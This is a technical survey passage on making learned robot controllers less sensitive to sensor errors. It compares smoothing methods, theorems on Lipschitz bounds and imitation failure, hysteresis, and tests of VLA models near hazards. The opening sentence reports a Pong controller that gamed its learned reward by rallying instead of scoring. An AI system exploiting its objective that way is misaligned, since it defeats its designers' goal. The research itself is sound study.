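A cost function inferred from demonstrations can also fail to match the designer's goal. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment with the video game Pong in which a controller trained on a learned reward kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of scoring.

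A smooth learned cost does not necessarily lead to a smooth controller either. Chaudhary and Ravindran proved a limited result in this direction. Suppose the cost has a Lipschitz constant L_c, the dynamics have a constant L_p, and the discount factor is γ. If γ·L_p is below 1, the best return that a robot can achieve from each state changes by at most

L_c/(1 − γ·L_p)

per unit change in the state. They then show that the best controller is also smooth, provided that a smooth rule turns these values into actions.

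Robots often fail to meet either condition. With a discount factor of 0.99, L_p has to be below about 1.01. The one-number robot whose tilt grows by 20% per cycle has a constant of at least 1.2, so the result does not cover it. A smooth rule for choosing actions is not always possible either. If an obstacle is straight ahead, passing it on the left and on the right may be equally good. When the obstacle's measured position shifts sideways by a millimetre, the best action switches direction, even though the best achievable return hardly changes.

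In the Hopper experiments, smoothing only the learned cost left the controller much more sensitive to input changes than smoothing both the cost and the controller. Designers who use imitation learning therefore have to train for input smoothness separately, just as they do with a hand-written reward. Proofs about smooth imitators also show that smoothness alone may not keep such a controller stable.

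## Can a controller be trained to tolerate input errors and still do its task?

Engineers can train a controller to react less to small changes in its observations, and in several simulated tasks such controllers earned as much reward as ordinary ones. They usually do this by penalising sensitivity during training. If the penalty is too strong, the controller performs worse, because a robot has to respond to real changes in its state. The main methods differ in which input changes they make the controller tolerate.

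### Penalties on the controller

Algorithms such as PPO and SAC adjust the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is low when the controller chooses actions with a high expected return. A designer can add a term to the loss that grows with the controller's sensitivity. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this term is a known function of the weights, so the algorithm can calculate directly how to change them to reduce it. The designer can also alter a recorded observation and penalise the difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered versions, even if the robot never received the altered one.

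The method that Mysore and colleagues tested on their quadrotor, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), adds two terms to the loss:

λ_T·‖π(oₜ) − π(oₜ₊₁)‖ + λ_S·‖π(oₜ) − π(oₜ + n)‖

The λ_T term encourages temporal smoothness by comparing the actions for successive observations. The λ_S term encourages input smoothness by comparing the action for an observation with the action for the same observation with random noise n added to every input. The designer bases the size of the noise on the expected sensor error.

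A random neighbour seldom lies in the controller's steepest direction. Suppose a controller with 48 inputs has a slope of 10 in one direction and 0 in all the others. An error of length 0.1 in the steep direction changes the action by 1, but a random error of the same length typically changes it by only 0.14. SR²L, the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020), therefore uses the worst neighbour within a distance ε:

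λ·max D(π(o), π(o + δ)), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here D measures how far apart the two sets of likely actions are. Finding the worst δ takes a step-by-step search at every update, which lengthens training.

L2C2, which Kobayashi published in 2022, scales the neighbours to the robot's own motion. If Δo is the change in the observation over one control cycle, the neighbour is

õ = o + σ·r·Δo

where σ is normally 1 and each input has its own random number r between −1 and 1. If a knee angle changes by 0.1 rad in a cycle and a gravity entry by 0.01, the neighbours vary the knee angle by up to 0.1 and the gravity entry by up to 0.01. The controller stays free to act very differently outside that range. The penalty is w·D(π(o), π(õ)), and the weight w is meant to be larger for closer neighbours.

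Kobayashi and Yamanaka found three faults in this method and corrected them in a 2026 revision:

- The weight depends on the largest of the random numbers. With 48 inputs, the largest averages 0.98 in size, so almost every neighbour counts as distant and gets close to the minimum weight. The revision raises this number to a high power, which spreads the weights out again.
- The original measure D cannot exceed 1 on average. When two actions are very different, it levels off and gives the training algorithm almost no indication of how to bring them closer. The revision uses a measure with no upper limit.
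- The original averages the penalties over a batch of data, so the worst cases get no priority. The revision uses T·ln Σ exp(penalty/T), where T is the average penalty. In a batch with penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the last one gets 83% of the influence on the update instead of 25%.

Many humanoid projects use a simplified version of L2C2 that draws a single random number for all the inputs. The neighbouring inputs it generates all lie along the robot's direction of motion, so in practice it is closer to a temporal penalty.

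Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, object that artificial neighbours may not match the states a robot really reaches. Their method, ASAP, uses only recorded transitions. An extra output of the network, p, predicts the next action from the previous observation, and the penalty is

‖π(oₜ) − p(oₜ₋₁)‖²

The prediction approximates the average action over all the states that could have followed oₜ₋₁, so the penalty pulls the actions for those states together. ASAP also penalises sudden changes in how fast the action is changing. Because ASAP uses only states that the robot can reach, it does not train on the unusual combinations of inputs that a wrong reading creates. This is a drawback if the aim is to tolerate sensor errors.

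A Lipschitz-constrained policy (LCP) has a penalty on the slope itself:

λ·‖∇ₒ log π(a|o)‖²

During training, the controller picks each action a at random around an intended action, and π(a|o) is the probability density of that choice. If the randomness has a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, the squared slope averages four times the sum of the squared entries in the Jacobian, so the penalty limits sensitivity in every input direction. It applies only at the observation itself, so it can miss a sharp change in the action a short distance away. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used this penalty to train a 33 kg humanoid that crossed rough terrain without cameras. The paper tested versions without other parts of its method, but none without this penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

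LipsNet builds the limit into the network. In essence, it divides the network's raw output f by its own steepest slope and multiplies the result by a coefficient K:

π(o) = K(o)·f(o)/‖J_f(o)‖

Training adjusts K and penalises large values. K can vary with the observation, so the controller can be steep where the task requires it. The robot must calculate the Jacobian at every control cycle, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider poorly suited to small onboard computers. A successor, LipsNet++, filters the inputs by frequency and moves the slope penalty into training.

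The table shows these methods applied to the hypothetical wheeled robot whose steering command is tanh(1000·y), assuming that the robot stays exactly on its line throughout training, so the sideways offset y never changes.

| Method | Input changes it restrains | Would it reduce the slope of 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| CAPS, temporal term | From one cycle to the next | No |
| CAPS, input term | Random | Yes |
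| SR²L | Worst within a set distance | Yes |
| L2C2, original or revised | Scaled to one cycle of motion | No |
| ASAP | Between possible next states | No |
| LCP | Every direction, very close by | Yes |
| LipsNet | Every direction, very close by | Yes |

In practice, exploration noise would push the robot off its line, and the other methods would then have some effect.

### Smoothing an imitation learner

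Chaudhary and Ravindran combined a worst-neighbour penalty with adversarial imitation learning, which learns a cost from the expert's demonstrations. The standard version is called GAIL, and theirs is called SPaCIL. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current controller in the simulator and record its observations.
2. For each observation, search within a distance of 0.01 for the neighbour that changes the action most. The search repeatedly moves the neighbour in the direction that increases the difference and pulls it back if it goes too far.
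3. Update the controller to lower the learned cost plus λ₁ times the average of these worst differences.
4. Update the cost network to distinguish the expert from the controller, with a penalty of λ₂ times the worst change in cost. This step uses a random mixture of the expert's and the controller's runs.

The cost penalty is narrower than its name suggests. The printed formula is

max ‖c(s, π(s)) − c(s, π(s̃))‖

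where s̃ is the altered state. The cost function c receives the same state s both times, and only the action changes. The penalty therefore limits how strongly the cost depends on the action, but not how strongly it depends on the state. It also nearly vanishes once the controller is smooth, because the two actions are then almost equal.

Chaudhary and Ravindran scored the trained controllers with their metric J. To compute it, they searched near each visited state for the steepest slope they could find, then averaged those slopes. A lower J means a less sensitive controller.

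| Task | Expert | GAIL | SPaCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12.3 | 12.9 | 7.8 |
| Walker2d | 56.6 | 117.3 | 35.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 23.9 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Ant | 6.4 | 1.54 | 0.93 |

SPaCIL was less sensitive than GAIL on every task, without losing performance. On Walker2d, its return was 4,398, compared with 4,224 for the expert. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, its return was 4,789, compared with 4,873 for the expert.

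On Ant, the expert's printed score is 6.4, which would make the expert about seven times as sensitive as SPaCIL. But the full entry is "6.4±3.81e-3", where e-3 means "divided by 1,000". If the e-3 was meant to apply to both numbers, the score is 0.0064 and the expert was far less sensitive than either learner.

On a fifth task, moving a simulated arm to a target, all three scores were below 0.0001. With such a small slope, the target's position should hardly affect the arm's movement, yet the expert did the task well. These scores may therefore be on a different scale from those for the other tasks.

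In the Hopper experiments with different penalty weights, penalizing the controller reduced its sensitivity, while smoothing the cost had no visible effect on it. With no penalty on the controller, J stayed between about 68 and 78 for every weight on the cost penalty, including zero. Adding the controller penalty to the cost penalty cut J from 68.7 to 9.6. Stronger controller penalties cut J to about 1 and then to below 0.001, but Chaudhary and Ravindran chose the weaker one as the best compromise with return.

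The size of the benefit is uncertain. With both penalties switched off, SPaCIL should be the same as GAIL, but its J was 67.7 in this experiment, while GAIL's was 12.9 in the main results. So SPaCIL's improvement on Hopper is about 86% or about 40%, depending on which baseline is right.

A low J can also mean that the controller does very little. When Chaudhary and Ravindran added random noise to the weights of a trained Hopper controller, J fell from 7.8 to 5.4 and the return fell from 3,663 to 384.

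### Does a smooth cost lead to a smooth controller?

Chaudhary and Ravindran included the cost penalty because of their theorem about smooth costs. The theorem shows that if γ·L_p is below 1, the slope of the best achievable return is at most L_c/(1 − γ·L_p), where L_c and L_p are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics.

The proof calculates the best return by looking ahead one more step at a time. It starts from an estimate of zero everywhere. If the current estimate has slope L_v, the next one has a slope of at most L_c + γ·L_p·L_v, so the limit after many steps is

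L_c·(1 + γ·L_p + (γ·L_p)² + …)

The sum is finite only if γ·L_p is below 1. The Hopper experiments used γ = 0.995, so the gap between two slightly different states must grow by less than about 0.5% per step. A one-legged robot that can topple over and repeatedly strikes the ground almost certainly breaks this condition.

The best return may still be a smooth function of the state when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. For example, the theorem does not cover the one-number robot, yet a good controller cancels a small tilt in one cycle, so a slightly different starting tilt barely changes the return.

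A second theorem derives a smooth controller from smooth returns, but one step in its proof is wrong. According to that step, the difference in an action's return between two states is at most a multiple of the difference between the states' best returns. Suppose going left earns 10 and going right earns 0 in one state, and the reverse is true in another. The best return is 10 in both states, but each action's return differs by 10. Chaudhary and Ravindran don't need this step, because their first theorem already limits how much any action's return changes with the state. But the repaired result still requires a smooth rule for turning returns into actions, which some tasks do not allow.

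### Can a temporal penalty reduce sensitivity to sensor errors?

Ahn and colleagues argue that designers often don't need an input penalty. Their method, CATS, penalises only the difference between successive actions and raises the penalty's weight steadily from zero during training. They base it on their proof that this penalty also makes actions more similar in states that share a next state.

Take one next state s′, and let u be a state the robot could have come from. Let μ(u) be the controller's intended action there, and let m be the average action over all such states. Then

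E‖μ(u) − μ(s′)‖² = E‖μ(u) − m‖² + ‖m − μ(s′)‖²

where E denotes the average over u. If v is another possible previous state, chosen independently, then

E‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² = 2·E‖μ(u) − m‖²

Let L_T be the average squared difference between successive actions, and let L_S be the average squared difference between actions in states that share a next state. Averaging both equations over all next states gives

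L_S = 2·L_T − 2·E‖m − μ(s′)‖² ≤ 2·L_T

For example, if two equally likely previous states have actions 0 and 1, and the next action is 0.5, then L_T is 0.25. Two independent choices of previous state differ half the time, so L_S is 0.5, which is exactly the limit.

The proof applies only to states that share a next state. In a simulator without random disturbances, two different states can lead to exactly the same next state only if the robot acts differently in them. Hopper has 11 inputs but only three motors, so the states that can share a next state with a given state differ from it in only about three of the 11 directions. Ahn and colleagues therefore also need to assume that nearby states often share possible next states.

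To test the effect, they recorded 10,000 runs of each controller and compared the actions in states whose next states were close together. On Hopper with PPO, using groups of 32 such states, the average squared difference between actions was 0.403 without the penalty and 0.009 with it. On Walker it fell from 0.608 to 0.054. These differences include directions the proof does not cover, so they are evidence for the wider claim, though they involve only states the robot reached.

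In a separate test with altered observations, CATS matched several methods with input penalties in every setting except a lunar-lander task with SAC. Ahn and colleagues then added noise to the next state used in the penalty on that task and a pendulum task. This made the controller less sensitive but also reduced its return.

Temporal and input smoothness are therefore more closely linked in training than the bounds on a finished controller suggest. A designer can try a temporal penalty first, but because the two properties are still different, the designer has to measure the controller's sensitivity to input errors afterwards.

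The one-number robot suggests why a temporal penalty can harm performance less than an input penalty. The robot stays up only if its gain k is above 0.2. An input penalty grows in proportion to k, so it keeps pushing the gain down, even below 0.2. A temporal penalty applies to the change between successive corrections, which is k·|k − 0.2| per degree of tilt. Lowering the gain from 1.2 to 0.3 cuts the input penalty to a quarter but this change to a fortieth, so lowering the gain further can reduce the temporal penalty only slightly. If the gain drops below 0.2, the tilt grows and successive corrections differ more and more.

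### Results with noisy observations

Without sensor noise, CATS reduced the roughness score of the commands by an average of 63.2% across five tasks and two algorithms. The largest reduction was 91.3%, on Ant with PPO. Its average return was at least as high as the ordinary controller's in all ten cases.

Ahn and colleagues then tested the Hopper and Walker controllers with noise in every reading. The table shows the average return without noise and with the strongest noise, which was up to half of each reading's normal standard deviation.

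| Task and algorithm | Ordinary | CAPS | LipsNet++ | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 → 1,343 | 2,440 → 1,500 | 1,878 → 1,228 | 3,002 → 1,743 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 → 1,114 | 2,856 → 1,063 | 2,570 → 1,384 | 3,046 → 1,846 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 → 1,652 | 3,626 → 2,398 | 2,344 → 2,109 | 4,071 → 2,427 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 → 2,902 | 4,651 → 3,082 | 4,419 → 3,692 | 4,714 → 3,583 |

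CATS had the highest return under strong noise in three of the four cases, but part of its lead was already there without noise. Noise reduced its return by 24% to 42%, compared with 31% to 58% for the ordinary controllers. LipsNet++, which limits sensitivity in every input direction, lost the smallest share in three cases. On Walker with PPO it lost only 10%, but it started from a much lower return. Direct limits on input sensitivity may therefore give more protection but reduce the return without noise more. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, up to ±934 for CATS, so the rankings are tentative.

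On the real Franka arm, CATS's roughness score was 0.105, almost the same as its 0.106 in simulation. A controller without an input penalty can therefore stay steady on a real robot. CATS reached more targets than CAPS with the 10 cm tolerance, but the difference could be due to chance.

### What smoothing costs

The effect on reward depends on the task. Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with four algorithms. CAPS made the commands smoother in all 16 cases, but the average reward fell in nine and rose in seven. The reward rose with every algorithm on Ant and fell with three of the four on the pendulum task, where the smoother controllers took longer to reach the goal. On their real quadrotor, using only the input penalty gave almost twice the tracking error of using only the temporal penalty.

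Ahn and colleagues also compared the penalties on Hopper and Walker at equal smoothness. CAPS with only its temporal term, CAPS with only its input term, and LipsNet++ earned similar returns when smoothing was moderate. When smoothing was strong, CAPS with only its temporal term preserved substantially more return than the other two.

Applying a strong penalty from the start of training can stop the robot from finding a good way to move. On the Ant task with SAC, the ordinary controller's return was 3,656, while CATS, which increases the penalty gradually, reached 4,251. When Ahn and colleagues used CATS's final penalty weight throughout training, the commands were smoother but the return was only 2,572. A gradual increase is easy to implement, but the designer still has to choose the final weight.

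All the methods lengthen training. In a test with PPO on Walker, the extra time ranged from 19.8% for CATS to 83.5% for the slowest method. CATS also adds only one setting to tune, while others add up to four. The extra time is modest for a single training run, but designers who have to search over several settings must train many controllers, and each one takes longer.

The comparison of returns may favour CATS. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves, with equal effort, but used settings from Kwak and Hwang's study for CAPS, L2C2 and ASAP. For CATS and LipsNet++, they chose the smoothest setting that kept the return close to the ordinary controller's, which partly explains why CATS's return did not drop.

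### Conflicting results for L2C2

Two 2026 studies from the same laboratory reached opposite results for the original L2C2. The table shows how much L2C2 changed the roughness score relative to an ordinary controller, where a negative number means smoother commands.

| Task and algorithm | Kwak and Hwang | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | −3% | +3% |
| Hopper, PPO | −21% | +29% |
| Walker, PPO | −4% | +4% |
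| Ant, SAC | +6% | −0.4% |
| Hopper, SAC | +4% | −17% |
| Walker, SAC | +4% | −15% |

The direction of the change differs in all six cases. Many of the changes are small compared with the variation between runs, so the simplest explanation is that L2C2 had little consistent effect. Kobayashi and Yamanaka agree that the original L2C2 barely smoothed the controller. They suggest that its good results in earlier work came from a separate part of the method, which smoothed the estimate of future return. Their assessment is fairly strong evidence against the original, since Kobayashi invented it.

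The revised L2C2 did better in Kobayashi and Yamanaka's own tests. It made the commands smoother on all three tasks with both algorithms and improved performance in every case except Hopper with one algorithm, but stronger smoothing made the robot slower on Ant. LCP gave inconsistent results in the same study and caused jitter on one task, though it might have done better with more tuning, since they chose its weight using only one task. Neither Ahn and colleagues nor Kwak and Hwang tested the revised L2C2.

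LipsNet's results also depend on whether it is combined with another method. In Kwak and Hwang's tests with SAC on Walker, limiting the network's slope with LipsNet alone did not make the commands steadier. The roughness score was 0.82 for the ordinary controller, 0.92 with LipsNet, and 0.49 with LipsNet and ASAP together.

### Which experiments test robustness?

Most of these studies measure how much the commands oscillate or how sensitive the controller is. Fewer measure whether the robot still does its task when its observations are wrong.

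| Study | Measures sensitivity directly | Measures oscillation | Adds sensor noise in testing | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mysore and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Quadrotor |
| Chaudhary and Ravindran | Yes | No | No | None |
| Kwak and Hwang | No | Yes | Only as part of some simulations | None |
| Kobayashi and Yamanaka | No | Yes | One level | Quadruped |
| Ahn and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Five levels | Arm |

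Mysore and colleagues write that the SR²L study also found better robustness to noise but did not measure whether the controllers were smoother. They could not obtain the study's code to compare SR²L with CAPS.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka also ran their revised method on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In ten trials, the revised controller used less energy than the ordinary one and followed speed commands about as well. When they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the ordinary controller fell and the revised one stayed up. This suggests that the revised controller tolerates sudden commands, but the sensors were working normally, so the trials did not test whether it tolerates sensor errors.

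Only Ahn and colleagues compared several levels of sensor noise, and they drew new random errors at every step. Such tests can favour a controller that copes badly with a constant bias, as the one-number robot does when its gain is low.

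## When is input smoothness the wrong demand, or not enough?

A robot sometimes has to respond sharply to a small change in what it observes, and limiting its controller's sensitivity then makes it less safe. In other situations a limit does no harm but does not remove the danger, because the controller gives the wrong command even when its readings are right, or because the joints do not carry out its commands.

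### Passing a pillar

A wheeled robot drives towards a pillar and can pass it on either side. A sensible rule steers left if the robot is left of the line through the pillar's centre and right if it is right of that line. If the steering angle changes continuously with the robot's sideways offset from the line, it must be zero at some offset, and a robot at that offset drives straight into the pillar.

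The robot also hits the pillar if it turns too little. Suppose it sets its steering angle once, needs at least 0.3 rad to clear the pillar, and steers by at most L·|y|, where L is the rule's Lipschitz constant. It then collides whenever

|y| < 0.3/L

If L is 2 rad/m, the collision band extends 15 cm to each side of the line. Raising L to 20 rad/m narrows it to 1.5 cm on each side, but no finite L removes it.

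Correcting the heading along the way also narrows the band. If the robot's heading is always 2·y, its offset y grows by a factor of about 7.4 for every metre it travels. To be 0.3 m to the side when it reaches a pillar one metre ahead, the robot must therefore start at least 4 cm off the line. A longer approach narrows the band further, but a robot that starts exactly on the line never leaves it.

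A discontinuous rule removes the band, for example by steering 0.3 rad to the left whenever y is zero or more and 0.3 rad to the right otherwise. But near y = 0, a millimetre error can reverse the steering. If the readings keep switching sides, the turns cancel out and the robot drives straight on.

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, found this problem in trained controllers. They used DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that picks from a fixed list of actions, to steer a simulated vehicle past an obstacle to a target. The trained controller passed on the left from the left half of the area and on the right from the right half. They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the vehicle's sideways position, in an area 3 units wide. Vehicles that started 0.15 units to either side of the centre line still got past, but one that started on the line crashed.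 In a second task, a controller trained with PPO had to move a point around a circle to a target. With the same amount of noise, a point that started directly opposite the target got stuck there.

### Remembering the choice

The robot can avoid both problems by storing its choice of side and changing it only when a reading is clearly on the other side. This is called hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid constantly switching on and off. Suppose a robot that has chosen left keeps steering left until it reads an offset below −0.1 m. If its errors never exceed 0.02 m, a robot near the line cannot get a reading that low, so it turns fully to the left and clears the pillar.

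de Priester and colleagues build this memory into a trained controller. They first train an ordinary controller and find the places where its actions send the vehicle in opposite directions. They split the area there, then extend each half across the split by simulating the motion backwards in time. This gives two overlapping regions, and they train a separate controller for each. A stored value, 0 or 1, selects the controller and changes only when the vehicle leaves that controller's region. With the same noise as before, the vehicle got past the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

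They require the overlap to be wider than the expected noise. A designer may want it wider still, because two readings of the same position can differ by 0.2 if each can be off by 0.1 in either direction.

The tests covered only two simple simulated tasks, each with one symmetrical choice. A walking robot with 48 inputs could face many such choices, and finding them all would be much harder. A robot steering around a pillar also has to settle on one side at some point, because switching sides just in front of the pillar would cause a collision.

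The rule with memory still has no finite Lipschitz constant. At an offset of −0.1 m, a tiny change in the reading can reverse the steering. But the robot reverses only once, and it cannot switch back until it reads an offset above +0.1 m. Requiring a low Lipschitz constant would exclude this rule and allow the continuous one that hits the pillar.

### Small changes that should change the action

Some small changes in an observation signal danger. Suppose a robot arm is moving at 0.25 m/s when a person's fingertip appears at the edge of the camera image. The arm should stop. The fingertip covers 40 pixels of a 224 × 224 colour image and changes each of their 120 colour values by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The length of this change is √(120 × 0.25), or about 5.5. Harmless grain that shifts every colour value by a random amount of up to 0.05 has a length of about 11, because it affects all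 150,528 values. By this measure, the grain is a bigger change than the fingertip.

To stop the arm, the controller needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.25/5.5, or about 0.045. But that constant would also allow the grain to change the arm's speed by up to 0.5 m/s. A tighter limit would reduce the response to grain but also keep the controller from stopping the arm. The designer needs a controller that responds strongly to fingertips and weakly to grain, and a single Lipschitz constant sets the same limit for both.

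Unexpected contact is easier to handle if the force sensor is accurate. Suppose an arm moving at 0.25 m/s should stop when it meets a force of 5 N. If its controller reduces the speed by 0.05 m/s per newton, the arm stops at 5 N, and a sensor error of 0.5 N changes its speed by only 0.025 m/s. The necessary sensitivity is acceptable because the smallest force that matters is ten times the error. A designer can make this comparison separately for each input. An unstable robot also needs a minimum gain on its tilt input, or it will fall.

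### Different limits in different directions

He and Nakamura (2026) wanted to control how much a humanoid yields when pushed. A low Lipschitz constant does not achieve that, so in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* they make the sensitivity limit depend on the direction of the input change.

Suppose a push moves one joint by a small angle δq. The PD controller resists with a torque of K_p times the gap between the target and actual angles. If the network does not react, the target stays where it was and the joint's stiffness is K_p. If the network moves the target by s·δq, the gap is smaller and the stiffness becomes

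K = K_p·(1 − s)

With a K_p of 100 N·m/rad, the stiffness is 100 N·m/rad when s is 0 but only 40 N·m/rad when s is 0.6. Making the joint softer therefore requires a more sensitive network, whose target moves with the joint when it is pushed. Reducing the network's sensitivity towards zero only brings the stiffness closer to K_p.

He and Nakamura start from a stiffness limit for each direction of a task. In one setting, the robot's centre of mass could have a stiffness of up to 200 horizontally but 20,000 vertically, so that the robot would give way to a shove without sagging. Their method converts these into joint stiffness limits, using the robot's geometry and which feet are on the ground. During training, it penalises the network only when the network's Jacobian makes the joints stiffer than allowed.

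They compared this with a single limit of 2.0 on the whole Jacobian. They could not set that limit much lower without making the robot unstable. In simulation, the robot with the single limit still responded stiffly when something struck its pelvis, while the robot with a low horizontal stiffness limit gave way more.

The robot's hand did not always keep to its stiffness limit. When a simulated force of 40 N pulled the hand down, its measured stiffness was about 1,000 N/m with a limit of 1,000, but about 400 with a limit of 200. With the lower limit, the hand should have moved at least 20 cm, but it moved only about 10.

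He and Nakamura tied a 2.5 kg weight to the hand of a real Unitree G1 humanoid and dropped the weight. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the direction-specific limits and in 2.4 seconds with a controller that had no sensitivity limit. When the robot stepped on foam pads, its body's rotation fluctuated about half as much with the limits as without them (0.247 compared with 0.472). These hardware comparisons left out the controller with the single limit, so they don't show that separate limits work better than one. They also tested pushes and uneven ground, not wrong readings. The method limits sensitivity only to joint positions, so it doesn't cover errors in the tilt estimate.

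### Why smooth imitators can fail

Sensitivity limits can also harm a controller that learns from demonstrations. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that imitation errors can grow exponentially covers smooth controllers that learn from recordings alone, have no memory of earlier states and add no randomness that varies with the state. For such a controller, some tasks exist in which its error when it runs is at least

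C·min(1.05^H·ε, 1/(M·L²))

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the error a good learner can achieve on the expert's data. L is the controller's Lipschitz constant, M is a limit on how quickly its slope can change, and C is a constant. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 after 50 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200.

The second term caps the error that the theorem guarantees, and the cap is higher for smoother controllers. It is 1 when L and M are both 1, but 0.004 when L is 5 and M is 10. The error the theorem guarantees is therefore smaller for a steeper controller, although the theorem does not show that a steeper controller would do well.

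The two systems that the learner cannot distinguish have two state variables each. The recordings of behaviour near the target show movement only in the second variable, and there the two experts act identically. If the learned controller copies them, the first variable x changes at each step, for one choice of the paper's settings, as follows:

System A: xₜ₊₁ = (a + 1.4)·xₜ

System B: xₜ₊₁ = (a − 0.9)·xₜ

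Here a is the learned controller's slope in the first variable, and its value cannot be determined from the recordings. A deviation dies out only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires a to be between −2.4 and −0.4 in System A and between −0.1 and 1.9 in System B. No value satisfies both. Even the best compromise, −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15% per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 reaches about 1 after 50 steps.

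If the controller did nothing, System A's factor would appear to be 1.4, but the system would still be stable because the second variable damps the first. The expert's actions cancel that link, so a controller that copies them also removes the damping.

Error on held-out demonstrations, the usual check during training, does not reveal the problem. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a network on a system of this kind, that error fell, but the network's error when it ran the system rose.

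A controller can avoid the failure in this construction if it breaks the condition on smoothness, memory or randomness. A controller with memory can infer which of the two systems it is controlling from how the system responds. A controller that carries out several actions before looking again gives the system time to settle by itself. A controller whose randomness varies with the state can also do better, but Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the improvement is only partial for a broad class of smooth random controllers.

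These remedies require a system that is stable without control, which a humanoid is not. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in systems without this stability, errors can double at every step, up to a limit, whatever kind of controller the learner uses. Demonstrations that cover a wide spread of states can still help, because the error of ordinary behaviour cloning then grows only in proportion to H. This result requires the expert to keep the system stable, but the system does not have to be stable by itself. For a walking robot, demonstrations that include stumbles and recoveries are therefore more promising than changing the type of controller.

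### Do generative controllers succeed because they are less smooth?

Many recent robot arms use generative controllers, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several steps. Older regression controllers output an action directly and are trained to minimise its squared distance from the expert's action. The pillar example illustrates the usual explanation for why generative controllers succeed. If half the demonstrations pass the pillar on the left and half on the right, a regression controller averages them and drives straight ahead, while a generative controller can pass on one side.

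*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested this explanation on 28 standard benchmarks. When both types of controller had the same network architecture, the generative ones were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which required high precision. One benchmark, Push-T, involves pushing a T-shaped block. In a position where going left or right was equally good, every action sampled from the generative controller went to the same side.

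Replacing the generative controller's action with the average of 64 samples lowered success on the Tool-Hang task only from 80% to 76%. Averaging would have been disastrous if half the samples went left and half went right. Retraining both types of controller on demonstrations that contained no randomness reduced the generative controller's lead on that comparison from 20 percentage points to 8.

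Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to two features that work only together. The controller refines its action in steps, each with its own training target, and training adds noise to the intermediate actions. To test this, they built a controller with just two steps and no randomness when it runs. On the LIBERO task group with the lowest success rates, it completed 82.2% of tasks, compared with 81.6% for the full generative controller and 78.0% for regression.

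They also estimated the controllers' Lipschitz constants. Starting from 100 recorded states, they slightly changed the robot's action so that it reached a nearby state, then measured how much the controller's next action changed.

| Task and input | Regression | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, state | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, state | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang, state | 1.71 | 1.41 |
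| Tool-Hang, images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

The generative controllers were less sensitive in every case, so steeper responses do not explain their success. Randomness does not explain it either, because the two-step controller worked without any. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a complex controller can avoid their worst case, but this does not show that generative controllers succeed on ordinary tasks for that reason.

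Low sensitivity does not explain success by itself either. The generative controller completed 99% of the Kitchen tasks, where its estimated sensitivity was 12.43, but only 80% of the Tool-Hang tasks, where it was 1.41. This comparison is rough because the tasks may use different scales. The estimates also cover only states the robot can reach, so they are weak evidence of how the controller responds to wrong readings.

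### Wrong actions from correct readings

Smoothing cannot correct an error that a controller makes consistently. If a controller learned from recordings whose labels place every cup 5 cm too far to the left, it would reach for the wrong spot each time, even if it were barely sensitive to noise.

Hazards missing from the training data cause a similar problem. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took simulated LIBERO scenes and added one hazardous or fragile object to each, without changing the instructions or the camera signal. They recorded the path of the robot's hand in the normal scene and placed the object where the hand would travel or grasp. They then moved it closer to that path, up to ten times, until the robot did something unsafe, such as hitting the object or picking up a dangerous one.

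The six VLA models tested behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of trials, averaged over ten groups of scenes. Even before the researchers adjusted the object's position, the rates in single trials ranged from 38.7% to 57.0%. In most unsafe trials, the robot was completing its task or at least handling the right objects, so the models had not simply broken down.

A model can be good at its task and still behave unsafely. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the normal tasks and OpenVLA 76.5%, but OpenVLA-OFT behaved unsafely more often (90.5% compared with 64.9%). One possible reason is that a weaker model often fails before it reaches the hazard. Zhang and colleagues put a hazard in every scene and searched for a harmful position, so these figures do not show what share of a robot's risks comes from hazards in its surroundings.

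The problem also occurred on real Franka arms. Two models succeeded in over 90% of trials on three simple tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl. When the researchers laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

The cameras recorded the knife correctly, so lower sensitivity to sensor errors would not have helped. It might even have made matters worse, because a knife covers a small part of the image, and a controller that ignores small changes may act as if the knife were not there.

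### Faults in the joints

A joint fault changes what happens after the controller has chosen its action. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, simulated an arm with one stuck or stiff joint and measured how many LIBERO tasks it completed. The table shows averages over faults in each of the seven joints for π0.5, a successor to π0. One column is for a version trained to tolerate altered inputs and commands, and another is for J-PARC, a method Jo and colleagues propose.

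| Fault | π0.5 | Trained for altered inputs and commands | With J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
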